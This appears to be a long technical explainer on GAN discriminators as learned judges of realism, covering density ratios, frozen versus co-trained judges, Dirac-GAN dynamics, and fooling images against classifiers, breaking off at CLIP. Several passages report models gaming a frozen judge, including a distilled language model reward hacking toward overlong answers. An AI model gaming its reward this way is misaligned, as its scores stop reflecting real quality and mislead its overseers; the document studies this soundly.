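# GAN training as optimization against a learned judge of realism

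## What does a GAN's discriminator learn to judge?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other so that one of them produces realistic data, most often images. The generator turns random numbers into an output. The discriminator takes either a real example from the training data or one of the generator's outputs, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training pushes the discriminator to tell the two apart and pushes the generator toward outputs that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

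The generator is an optimizer, and the discriminator is a learned judge whose score it raises. Engineers now use the same arrangement well outside image generation. When nobody can write a formula for "looks right", they can train one network to recognize it and optimize another to raise the first one's score. Whether this works depends on how long the score keeps measuring the same thing during optimization, and what it measures is narrower than the word "realism" suggests.

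### The game and its two losses

The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random noise from some simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and computes an output $G(z)$. Fresh noise gives fresh outputs, so the generator has a probability distribution over outputs; call it $p_g$, and call the distribution of the real data $p_{\text{data}}$. The discriminator $D$ gives each output $x$ a score $D(x)$. Goodfellow and colleagues trained both networks on a single objective, the discriminator to maximize it and the generator to minimize it:

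$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \underset{\text{real } x}{\text{average}}\,\big[\log D(x)\big] \;+\; \underset{\text{noise } z}{\text{average}}\,\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator scores real examples near 1, and the second is high when it scores generated outputs near 0. Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the discriminator's objective is the standard cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier, with a batch of real examples labeled 1 and a batch of generated ones labeled 0. The generator has no direct access to real images, according to the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), so it learns about faces or digits only through the discriminator.

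Each round of training takes $k$ gradient steps on the discriminator with the generator fixed, then one step on the generator with the discriminator fixed. To update the generator, the algorithm backpropagates from the score through the discriminator's layers to the output, then into the generator's weights, so each step shifts the outputs slightly in a direction that raises the score. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$ on handwritten digits, small photographs of faces and the CIFAR-10 set of tiny images, and did not claim that their samples were better than those of existing methods.

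The minimax objective gives the generator a weak training signal early on, when it has the most to learn. The generator's outputs are plainly wrong at that stage, so the discriminator assigns them probabilities near zero and the term $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ goes flat. A discriminator normally computes a raw score $h$, the logit, and converts it to a probability $D$ with the logistic function. The slope of $\log(1 - D)$ with respect to $h$ is $-D$, so an output with $D = 0.01$ gives the generator a signal of size 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has a slope of $1 - D$, or 0.99 for the same output.

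This second version, the non-saturating loss, has the same fixed point as the first and became the usual choice. Goodfellow's tutorial describes the motivation as heuristic. The aim is to keep the gradient strong for whichever network is losing. Both versions use the same discriminator loss, so the best possible discriminator is also the same.

### The ideal score is a density ratio

Suppose the discriminator could take any value at any output, with no limit on its size or its training data. For a fixed generator, the objective is then a sum over outputs in which each $x$ contributes

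$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x)).$$

No term depends on the score at any other output, so each score can be set on its own. Write $a$ for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_g(x)$ and $y$ for the score. The derivative of $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. That gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

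Dividing $D^*$ by $1 - D^*$ gives the density ratio $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_g(x)$, which is how much more probable an output is under the real data than under the generator. The ideal logit is the logarithm of this ratio. It is zero, and $D^*$ is 0.5, wherever the generator produces an output as often as it occurs in the data. Goodfellow's tutorial treats estimating this ratio as what sets GANs apart from other generative models, and suggests that the discriminator is more like a teacher than an adversary because it estimates the ratio and passes it on to the generator.

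If the generator matches the data perfectly, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.5 on every output that occurs. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the game's only optimum. With an ideal discriminator, the objective equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. They also proved that the generator reaches this optimum if the discriminator reaches its own optimum in every round and the updates act on $p_g$ directly. Real training meets neither condition, because the discriminator is always somewhat short of its optimum and the updates act on network weights.

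*DMAD* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how close a trained discriminator comes to the ideal one, using two nearby mixtures of Gaussians for which the true gradient of the log ratio of their densities has a formula. The trained discriminator's gradient had a normalized mean squared error of 0.144, against 1.539 for a rival method that estimates a gradient for each distribution separately and subtracts one from the other. This is encouraging, but the test kept the generator's distribution fixed, whereas in GAN training it changes as the generator learns.

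### Three possible outputs

To illustrate the formula, suppose there are only three possible outputs, A, B and C. Half of the real data is A, half is B, and C never occurs. The first generator produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the second reverses these percentages.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First generator | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ideal score against the first generator | 0.36 | 0.83 | undefined |
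| Second generator | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ideal score against the second generator | 0.83 | 0.36 | undefined |
| Perfect generator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ideal score against the perfect generator | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

The score of A against the first generator is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.9)$, or 0.36, and that of B is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.1)$, or 0.83. A and B are equally common in the data and, by any everyday standard, equally real. B scores higher only because this generator makes too little of it. If the generator's proportions of A and B swap, the scores swap too, although A, B and the data are unchanged. An ideal discriminator's score is therefore a correction for one particular generator rather than a fixed standard of realism, and it goes out of date as soon as that generator changes.

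In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator to separate a teacher model's text answers from a student model's. They prove that its ideal score is again the log ratio, here of the teacher's probability of giving an answer to the student's, up to a constant for each prompt. In their example, the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another kind 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. The ideal scores of the two kinds then differ by $\log 16$, about 2.77. If half of the student answers come instead from an older pool in which both kinds were equally common, the gap shrinks to about 2.01, even though the teacher hasn't changed.

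A target that moves with every update can also keep the two networks from converging. Goodfellow's tutorial shows this with a toy game in which one player adjusts a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ small while the other adjusts $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, but simultaneous gradient descent in infinitesimal steps circles it forever at a constant distance. Some games do converge, but when Goodfellow wrote the tutorial, no theory predicted whether a GAN would.

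The column for C is more troubling. Neither the data nor any of the generators produces C, so its term in the objective is zero times a logarithm, and the loss is the same whether the discriminator scores C at 0.01 or 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined outside the outputs that the data or the generator produces, and according to the tutorial, points never visited in training "have undefined behavior". A real network still returns a score for C, as a by-product of its architecture and what it learned from A and B. If that score is high, C may be a blind spot, a departure from real data that the discriminator does not penalize.

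Almost all possible arrangements of pixels fall in C, because neither the camera nor the generator has produced them. The loss constrains the discriminator's score for such an output only after the generator starts producing it. If the first generator puts 1% of its probability on C, the ideal score there becomes $0/(0 + 0.01) = 0$, but the discriminator has to train on those new outputs before its actual score falls.

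The gap also affects the direction in which the generator moves, because the generator's gradient depends on how the score changes between outputs, and the ideal score at one point does not depend on any other point. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Continuity in Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) considers the extreme case, in which real and generated outputs do not overlap. The ideal discriminator then gives 1 to every real output and 0 to every generated one, and its slope at a generated output carries no information about where the real data lie. The paper attributes the instability of early GANs to this and studies a Lipschitz constraint as a remedy, which limits how steeply the score can change as the output changes. According to *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), the ideal discriminator's gradient at a generated sample, where it is not zero, points toward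 some real sample under such a constraint. Practical networks have some smoothness even without a constraint, so they rarely behave as badly as the extreme case. Still, much of what steers the generator comes from the discriminator's architecture and the constraints on it rather than from the classification loss.

### What a score of one half can mean

The theory predicts that a discriminator will perform at chance against a perfect generator. A discriminator too weak to find any difference between real and generated samples would also perform at chance, so this result alone says little about how good the generator is.

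In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to multiply four-digit numbers without using an exact check of its answers, although one was available. Instead, the reward for each well-formed answer was the probability, estimated by a second model acting as judge, that the answer came from a reference set of correct products. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the generator reached 94.9% accuracy on held-out problems, about the same as training on the exact check, while the judge's accuracy fell toward 0.5. An ideal judge would do roughly the same, because when only 5% of the generated answers are wrong, the other 95% are identical to the references, and no judge could exceed 0.5 accuracy by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

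The judge stayed above chance throughout on another of their tasks, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. They suggest this may be because many different expressions are correct, so a right answer can still differ in style from the reference answers. This fits the formula well, since a density ratio reflects any difference in frequency, whether or not it matters. Resembling the reference set is therefore different from being correct, but in this experiment the two overlapped enough for the generator to keep improving.

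### Where adversarial training stands now

GANs no longer lead image generation. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many small steps, proved more stable to train, and *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) describes how they overtook GANs in quality and diversity soon after 2020. Diffusion models and the closely related flow models, which learn a velocity that carries noise to data, are now the dominant approach, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), although models that build an image token by token have made something of a comeback. Diffusion is slow, because an image can take tens to hundreds of passes through the network, where a GAN needs one. Much of the adversarial training in 2025 and 2026 therefore turns a slow diffusion model into a student that needs only one to four steps. ByteDance's image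 model *Seedream 4.0* (2025) uses a trainable discriminator to do this, and Yu and colleagues do the same for video. In language modelling, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a discriminator to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. Discriminators also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to raise a score. *AdvDMD* (2026) rewards an image generator with a discriminator's "realism score", and *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the result of a correctness test by the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the answer.

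### Frozen and co-trained judges

Learned judges of realism differ in whether they keep training while something else optimizes against them. A *frozen judge* has fixed weights during that optimization. A *co-trained judge* keeps training on the optimizer's current outputs, as the discriminator in a standard GAN does. In conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback, the judge is a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and it is usually frozen. According to Ye and colleagues, engineers train it once on a fixed dataset and then optimize the language model against it.

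In practice, the boundary is a matter of degree. Even a GAN's discriminator is fixed during each generator step, so what matters is how much the generator changes between discriminator updates. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then map much of its noise to the same output, an early description of mode collapse. But updating the judge as often as possible is not always best. Bou and colleagues skip updates whenever their judge's running accuracy rises above a threshold, so that it does not become too strong too quickly for the generator to learn from. They also limit how many updates they skip in a row.

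In the example with three outputs, a co-trained judge lowers its score for B as the generator shifts toward B. A judge trained against the first generator and then frozen still scores B at 0.83 even when the generator produces only B, and its score for C stays wherever training happened to leave it.

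## What happens when the discriminator stops learning?

Once a discriminator's weights stop changing, the generator faces an ordinary maximization problem, and the solution need not resemble the data. A generator that produces each output $x$ with probability $p_g(x)$ earns an average score of

$$\sum_x p_g(x)\,D(x).$$

Against a fixed discriminator, any distribution confined to the generator's highest-scoring outputs is optimal, as *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) states in a lemma. This is because the average score can't exceed the highest score, and equals it only when all the probability is on outputs with that score. Taking the logarithm of the score doesn't change this, because the same outputs still score highest.

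In the example with outputs A, B and C, the judge frozen after training against the first generator scores B at 0.83 and A at 0.36, so the generator's best response is to produce only B. A perfect generator would score only about 0.6. Training doesn't constrain the judge's score for C, and if that score happened to be 0.9, the best response would be to produce only C.

Freezing the discriminator at the ideal end point doesn't solve the problem. It then scores A and B at 0.5 each, so every mixture of the two gets the same score and nothing keeps the generator at the right proportions. Training still pushes the generator toward any C that scores above 0.5.

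The best response is a limiting case, though, because a real generator moves in small steps from where it already is and may never reach C.

### A generator update inverts the discriminator

Weber (2021), in *Exploiting the Hidden Tasks of GANs*, showed that each generator update is equivalent to two simpler operations. The first leaves the generator alone and changes its output. Take an image $x = G(z)$ and shift its pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the generator's loss $L$, which makes the discriminator rate the image as more real:

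$$x' = x - \lambda_1 \nabla_x L.$$

Weber calls $x'$ an inverse example because the calculation runs the classifier backwards, from the label "real" to an image. The second operation treats $x'$ as a target and takes one gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|G(z) - x'\|^2$, with learning rate $\lambda_2$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the generator's output with respect to its weights, the gradient of that error is $J^\top(x - x')$, which equals $\lambda_1 J^\top \nabla_x L$. The weights therefore change by $-\lambda_1\lambda_2 J^\top \nabla_x L$, which, by the chain rule, is exactly the standard generator update with learning rate $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Most GANs use optimizers with momentum, which Weber argues complicates the algebra but doesn't change the task.

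The first operation also produces adversarial examples, which are images with a small computed change that flips a classifier's answer, often without any visible difference. Weber makes the same comparison, noting that inverting a classifier by gradient descent often produces an image that looks almost the same as the starting one but gets the desired label. Following the gradient raises the score whether or not the change makes a face more lifelike.

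Two safeguards keep such changes from accumulating in a normal GAN. First, the generator has to make every change through weights that all its outputs share. Weber's analysis of a toy case shows that the discriminator's gradient with respect to the output is multiplied by $JJ^\top$, a matrix that depends on what the generator can easily represent. Second, the discriminator trains on the altered outputs and learns to lower their scores. Freezing the discriminator removes the second safeguard.

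Weber's experiments suggest that how far the generator is trained toward each set of targets matters. On a standard face GAN, separating the two operations and adjusting their learning rates improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 72.4 to about 63. FID compares statistics that a trained network computes from real and generated images, and lower scores are better. Dividing the inversion into as many as five smaller steps made little difference, but taking a second regression step toward the same targets made the images worse, occasionally catastrophically.

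### The smallest GAN, with and without a frozen judge

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, introduced the Dirac-GAN, which is small enough that its training can be solved by hand. All the real data sits at 0. The generator has one parameter $\theta$ and always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator has one parameter $\psi$ and gives an input $x$ the score $\psi x$. The name comes from the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point.

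In the simplest version, both networks use the score itself as their loss, with a high score meaning "real". The generator moves its output toward higher scores at a speed equal to the slope of the score, so $\theta' = \psi$. The discriminator tries to increase the score of the data minus the score of the generated output. The data always scores 0 and the output scores $\psi\theta$, so this difference is $-\psi\theta$, which gives $\psi' = -\theta$.

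If the generator starts at $\theta = -1$ with $\psi = 1$, the judge correctly points toward the data. If the judge is then frozen, the generator moves at speed 1, reaches the data at time 1 and keeps going. By time 10 it is at 9, with a score of 9 against 0 for real data, so the output farthest from the data has the best score of the run. The non-saturating loss slows the drift because its slope shrinks as the estimated probability approaches 1, but the generator still passes the data at about time 1.6, is near 2 by time 10 and never turns back.

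If the discriminator keeps training, the equations become those of Goodfellow's toy game with the product $xy$, and the generator circles. $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant, since its rate of change is $2\theta\psi - 2\psi\theta = 0$. The generator reaches the data at about time 0.8, when the slope is steepest, so it overshoots. The discriminator's slope then reverses and pulls the generator back. From this start, the generator never gets more than 1.41 away from the data, but it never settles. Mescheder and colleagues trace this to the discriminator's loss, which doesn't push the slope toward zero even when the generator is exactly on the data. With finite steps, updating both players at once makes the circle grow at any learning rate, while alternating updates produced stable cycles in their experiments.

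Their remedy, now known as the $R_1$ penalty, charges the discriminator for steep slopes at real data:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right].$$

In the Dirac-GAN this is $\gamma\psi^2/2$, and the discriminator's equation becomes $\psi' = -\theta - \gamma\psi$. Combined with $\theta' = \psi$, this gives the equation of a spring with friction. For $\gamma$ below 2 the generator spirals into the data, and for larger values it settles there without circling.

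| | Generator at time 0 | Generator at time 1 | Generator at time 10 | Slope of the score at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | −1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Co-trained judge | −1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.38 |
| Co-trained judge with $R_1$, $\gamma = 1$ | −1 | −0.13 | 0.008 | −0.002 |

The penalty works by changing how the judge learns, so freezing the judge is still unsafe. If the judge in the last row stopped learning at time 10, its slope of −0.002 would push the generator through the data and past it, although the generator would take more than 400 units of time to get a distance of 1 away.

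For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues proved only that training with $R_1$ converges if it starts close enough to the solution. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that this condition matters in practice. On a dataset of handwritten digits combined to make 1,000 equally common types of image, training with $R_1$ alone soon diverged. With a loss that compares each generated image with a real one, no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 stabilized it. The discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images, where $R_1$ doesn't limit it. Adding the same penalty on generated images made training stable.

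### A language model trained against a frozen discriminator

Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which Ye and colleagues used to imitate GPT-5-Chat, allows a controlled comparison in a large model. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. For each prompt, it learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student is trained by reinforcement learning, with the score of its own answer as the reward. No gradient passes through the text, so Weber's decomposition does not apply, though the best-response argument still does.

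In the frozen version, Ye and colleagues first trained the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch (a full pass through the data). They then held the student fixed and trained the discriminator on its output for two epochs. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After around 300 steps, the student was reward hacking, and its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (word pieces), near the limit of 1,536. The teacher averages about 329 tokens on the main test set. In the co-trained version, they warmed up the student and discriminator together for one epoch, then trained them against each other for two, and saw no sign of reward hacking.

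Besides freezing, the two versions differ in the answers their discriminators were trained on. The frozen discriminator had trained on answers from one fixed student, while the co-trained one had trained on answers from a student that changed throughout its warm-up. Warm-up also affects the results, since removing the discriminator's warm-up lowered the co-trained student's score on the main test from 50.8 to 49.0. A cleaner test would stop updating the co-trained discriminator partway through a run. Still, the warm-up probably doesn't explain the runaway length, because a discriminator trained only on answers of ordinary length has no data on answers four times as long, however many epochs it trains for.

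The claim that the co-trained version stays stable "through thousands of training steps" also needs qualification. A full run lasts about 2,400 steps, and roughly a third of them are warm-up. The co-trained students still wrote longer answers than the teacher, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 414 tokens, up from 345 before training. Ye and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers stayed within an acceptable length. So co-training prevented a collapse in this experiment, but answer length may still have drifted somewhat.

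Other comparisons of frozen and retrained judges found similar results. In *Cooper* (2025), a language model's accuracy on math problems fell from 58% to below 52% as its reward from a frozen judge jumped to nearly 1, while retraining the judge prevented the collapse. In *CoRe* (2026), which trains video generators, a frozen judge scored generated videos further and further above real ones, while retraining the judge kept the gap near zero. But a generator can also exploit a judge that is still learning, as happened in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026). All three training runs improved for 15 to 20 steps and then deteriorated, and by step 50 one was 25% worse than the reference model. By then the judge had again become better at telling real data from generated, but the generator's rising reward no longer tracked realism.

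### Two art projects that did not optimize for realism

Artists have also optimized images against trained discriminators, but the direction of the optimization limits what the results show. In *Amplifying The Uncanny*, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2020) took a StyleGAN model that generates lifelike faces, froze its discriminator and trained the generator to produce images that the discriminator rated as *fake*. After 500 steps, the faces had turned deep red, with blue shadows around misaligned eyes. After 2,000 steps, the generator produced effectively one image, a crude poster-like mask, whatever noise it received.

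The best-response argument predicts this collapse, since minimizing a fixed score is the same as maximizing its negative. The objective doesn't reward variety, so the generator loses it. The images looked fake and the discriminator rated them as fake, so the experiment doesn't show that an unrealistic image can get a high realism score. The results depended heavily on when the discriminator was frozen. An earlier one, from a stage when the model made smaller images, led to washed-out faces, while a later one led to hard, geometric noses and mouths.

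*Discriminator Synthesis* (Porres, 2021) adapts DeepDream, a technique that changes an image to strengthen whatever patterns a chosen layer of a network responds to. Its method, Discriminator Dreaming, targets the intermediate layers of StyleGAN2 discriminators instead of raising or lowering the score. Porres reported that the last layers, which produce the score, "added little of interest". The pictures show which patterns the discriminator computes on the way to its score, not which images would score as most real.

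### When a frozen discriminator improves samples

Attempts to make a GAN's images look better after training provide better evidence on raising the score of a frozen discriminator, and several of them worked. The gentlest method discards some images. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) keeps each generated output with a probability proportional to its density ratio, so the output with the highest ratio is always kept.

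With the first generator from the earlier example, the ratio is $0.5/0.9$, or 0.56, for A and $0.5/0.1$, or 5, for B. Dividing both by 5 means that rejection sampling keeps one A in nine and every B. Out of 100 samples, it keeps 10 of the 90 A's and all 10 B's, which matches the data exactly. The same frozen scores made "always produce B" the generator's best response, but rejection sampling applies them only once, as a correction to the generator's current proportions.

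Real discriminators only approximate the ratio, and the exact rule rejects too many samples. Azadi and colleagues found that 98.9% of 20,000 generated samples had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted, so they relaxed the rule. They also updated the discriminator by fitting a new final layer on 10,000 real images and 10,000 from the finished generator. On images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, FID improved from 14.79 to below 14. The Inception Score (IS), which is higher when an image classifier's labels are confident and varied, rose from 62.4 to 76.1. Both metrics depend on a frozen network, so a simpler test on a grid of 25 clusters of points is useful because it needed none. The share of samples that fell close to a cluster rose from 70% to 90%, and no cluster disappeared. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) tried a similar filter on a language model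 but advised against it because it did little to improve the trade-off between quality and diversity.

Other methods alter samples as well as selecting them. By 2023, *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* could list half a dozen successors to Azadi and colleagues' method, including one by Ansari, Ang and Soh (2020), in *Refining Deep Generative Models via Discriminator Gradient Flow*, that reported gains on text as well as images. An early example is Discriminator Optimal Transport, from Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*. It starts from a generated output $y$ and searches for the $x$ that minimizes

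$$\|x - y\| - \frac{D(x)}{K},$$

where $K$ is an estimate of the steepest slope of the score. Moving a distance of 1 can then gain at most 1 from the score and costs 1 in distance, so a long journey never pays. In the frozen Dirac-GAN, this removes the generator's reason to run off to 9, although it doesn't mark 0 as the place to stop: every point from −1 upward is equally good. This search improved samples of two-dimensional data. When Tanaka dropped the distance term and simply climbed the score, the samples bunched together too tightly or lost parts of the data's shape. The search over outputs did not work on images, so Tanaka searched over the generator's input instead, looking for a noise vector close to the original one whose image scores higher. On CIFAR-10, 20 steps of this second version improved the FID of one model from 20.7 to 15.8.

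*CoachGAN*, by Brodie, Rasmussen and colleagues, leaves out the distance term and limits the number of steps instead. It freezes both networks and adjusts only the generator's input noise vector. With ten steps, FID improved from 17.95 to 16.43 on celebrity faces and from 35.29 to 34.38 on CIFAR-10, but got slightly worse on bedrooms, from 24.22 to 24.34. When a face already looked realistic, the procedure moved it toward features the discriminator scored highly, including centered, front-facing poses, brighter images and less baldness, without making it more realistic. This is a small-scale version of the best response, since each face drifts toward the most highly rated type.

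### What separates mild from heavy optimization

The same frozen discriminator gives very different results depending on what the search can change. Tanaka tried adjusting pixels directly instead of the generator's input and got noise resembling adversarial examples, as did Brodie and colleagues. Tanaka got this noise even with a penalty for moving away from the original image. Searching through the generator's input helps because every candidate is an output the generator can produce, and the discriminator was trained on outputs of that kind.

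Selection is safer still, because a filter that keeps one sample in five can make no output more than five times as common. If the generator hits one of the judge's blind spots once in a million samples, filtering can raise that to at most five in a million, however highly the judge scores those samples. Training the generator has no such limit. Each training step starts where the last one ended, rather than from the original generator as each refined sample does, so small errors in the same direction add up. This is how 300 steps of reinforcement learning could take GAD's student to answers outside its frozen judge's training data.

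*Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu, Kothari and Alahi, 2019) gives two reasons why a discriminator from ordinary training may pass a badly refined sample as real. First, the discriminator closely fits the generator's own outputs and is less reliable in regions it has not explored. Second, the ratio of data density to generator density can be very large where the generator almost never produces samples, even if real data is rare there too. An output with density 0.001 in the data and 0.00001 under the generator has a ratio of 100 and an ideal score of 0.99, although it is very unusual among real examples.

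One remedy they propose is to stop refining a sample once its score reaches the median score of real data. In the frozen Dirac-GAN that median is 0, so the rule would stop the generator at exactly the right point. In images and video, however, many different outputs can share a score, and *CoRe* points out that a sample can match the reward of a good real video without matching its quality. Liu and colleagues therefore also alternate between refining samples and retraining the discriminator on them, while the generator stays frozen.

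## What comes out when images are optimized against a frozen classifier or CLIP?

Most frozen judges of images were never part of a GAN. An ordinary image classifier is trained to distinguish categories, such as lions and libraries, rather than real pictures from generated ones. Anyone who has its weights can optimize an image against it without training a generator, so the search can reach any arrangement of pixels.

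### Gradient ascent on pixels

A classifier computes a logit for each class and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label. Gradient ascent on pixels keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. It starts from gray or random noise, runs the image through the network and backpropagates from a chosen class $y$ to the input. This gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the probability of that class. Each step then moves all the pixel values slightly in those directions:

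$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

Optimization can easily raise a classifier's probability for "lion" without making the image look more like a lion, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, scaled here from 0 to 1. Suppose that, near the current image, the logit for "lion" is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that average 0.01 in size. Changing every number by 1/255, which is too little to see, adds about 5.9 to the logit if each change is in the direction that raises the logit. If the other logits stay the same, the probability of "lion" rises from 1% to 79%.

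The probability also measures something narrower than resemblance. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)},$$

which depends on how the classes compare with each other, not on how probable the image is overall. Suppose the term for "lion" is $10^{-50}$ and the terms for all other classes add up to $10^{-54}$. The image is practically impossible as a photograph of anything, yet an ideal classifier would label it a lion with 99.99% confidence. A real classifier is less dependable still. Its training loss covers only natural images and, as with output C in the earlier example, leaves its answers everywhere else to its architecture.

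### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, optimized images to get high confidence scores from two networks, LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which classifies photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Gradient ascent produced images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence but that were mostly unrecognizable to people. Their main experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's output. It keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class, makes a randomly altered copy of one of them, and substitutes the copy in any class where it scores higher.

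The experiment used two image encodings. The direct encoding stores every pixel value, and mutating those values produces images that look like television static. The indirect encoding evolves a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position, so its images tend to have symmetry and repeated motifs. CPPNs can also produce recognizable images, as visitors to a website had already shown by breeding pictures from the ones they liked.

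On digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like handwriting. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 classes. The CPPN encoding reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the 86.7% that AlexNet gives to real photographs it classifies correctly, so confidence alone couldn't separate these patterns from photographs.

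The CPPN images shared some features with their target classes. The "starfish" contains the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many of the images repeat one motif, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network responds to parts and textures more than to the overall structure of an object. When the scores of three different networks were averaged, the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes after 4,000 generations.

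The search method also affected the images. In the gradient experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tried three regularizers, which push the search toward simpler or smoother images regardless of the classifier's score. They shrank the pixel values toward the average image at every step, blurred the image slightly, and set the faintest pixels to zero. The resulting images were more recognizable, but the classifier's confidence in them was slightly lower.

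Newer classifiers have the same weakness. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, reran both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks. ViT-B/16, a transformer, was the easiest to fool with static. With the same search budget, the median confidence was 95% on ViT-B/16, compared with 26% on AlexNet. Their own simpler method, also called SPOOF, starts with a black image, repeatedly changes one color value of one random pixel, and keeps each change that raises the confidence. After 50,000 tries per class, it reached a median confidence of 99.6% on ViT-B/16, with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed.

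### Retraining the classifier on its mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues tried adding CPPN fooling images to the training data under a new label and training again. On digits, new searches still succeeded after they had retrained the network 14 times and fooling images made up about a quarter of its training set. The network's median confidence in the new fooling images fell to between 72% and 76% in two of the rounds but recovered each time, and it was 99.15% in the last. On ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%.

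They suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. In a further test that supports this, they gave the retrained ImageNet classifier 70 of the recognizable pictures that people had bred with CPPNs, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect an artifact common to CPPN images, whether or not they resembled anything. Detecting this artifact helps against a search that can produce only CPPN images, but it doesn't teach the network more about what a lion looks like.

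Gupta and colleagues also retrained their classifiers on fooling images, but changed only the last layer, and most of the searches recovered.

| Network | Search | Layers retrained | Median confidence before | Median confidence after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CPPN | All | 99.99% | 99.15%, after 14 rounds | Nguyen and colleagues |
| AlexNet | CPPN | All | 88.1% | 11.7% | Nguyen and colleagues |
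| AlexNet | CPPN | Last only | 90.8% | 84.0% | Gupta and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | Static | Last only | 79.5% | 2.6% | Gupta and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | Static | Last only | 99.5% | 99.95% | Gupta and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | Last only | 99.6% | 99.99%, with three times as many tries | Gupta and colleagues |

The two AlexNet rows suggest that retraining must include the layers that compute the features. If those layers respond similarly to a CPPN pattern and a starfish, a new last layer has little information for telling them apart. The comparison isn't exact, since the two teams trained their networks separately and used different sets of fooling images.

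### CLIP and why its score leads to noise

A classifier has a fixed list of classes. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, can score an image against any text. One network turns the image $x$ into a vector $g(x)$, another turns the caption $c$ into a vector $f(c)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,c) = \frac{g(x)\cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|}.$$

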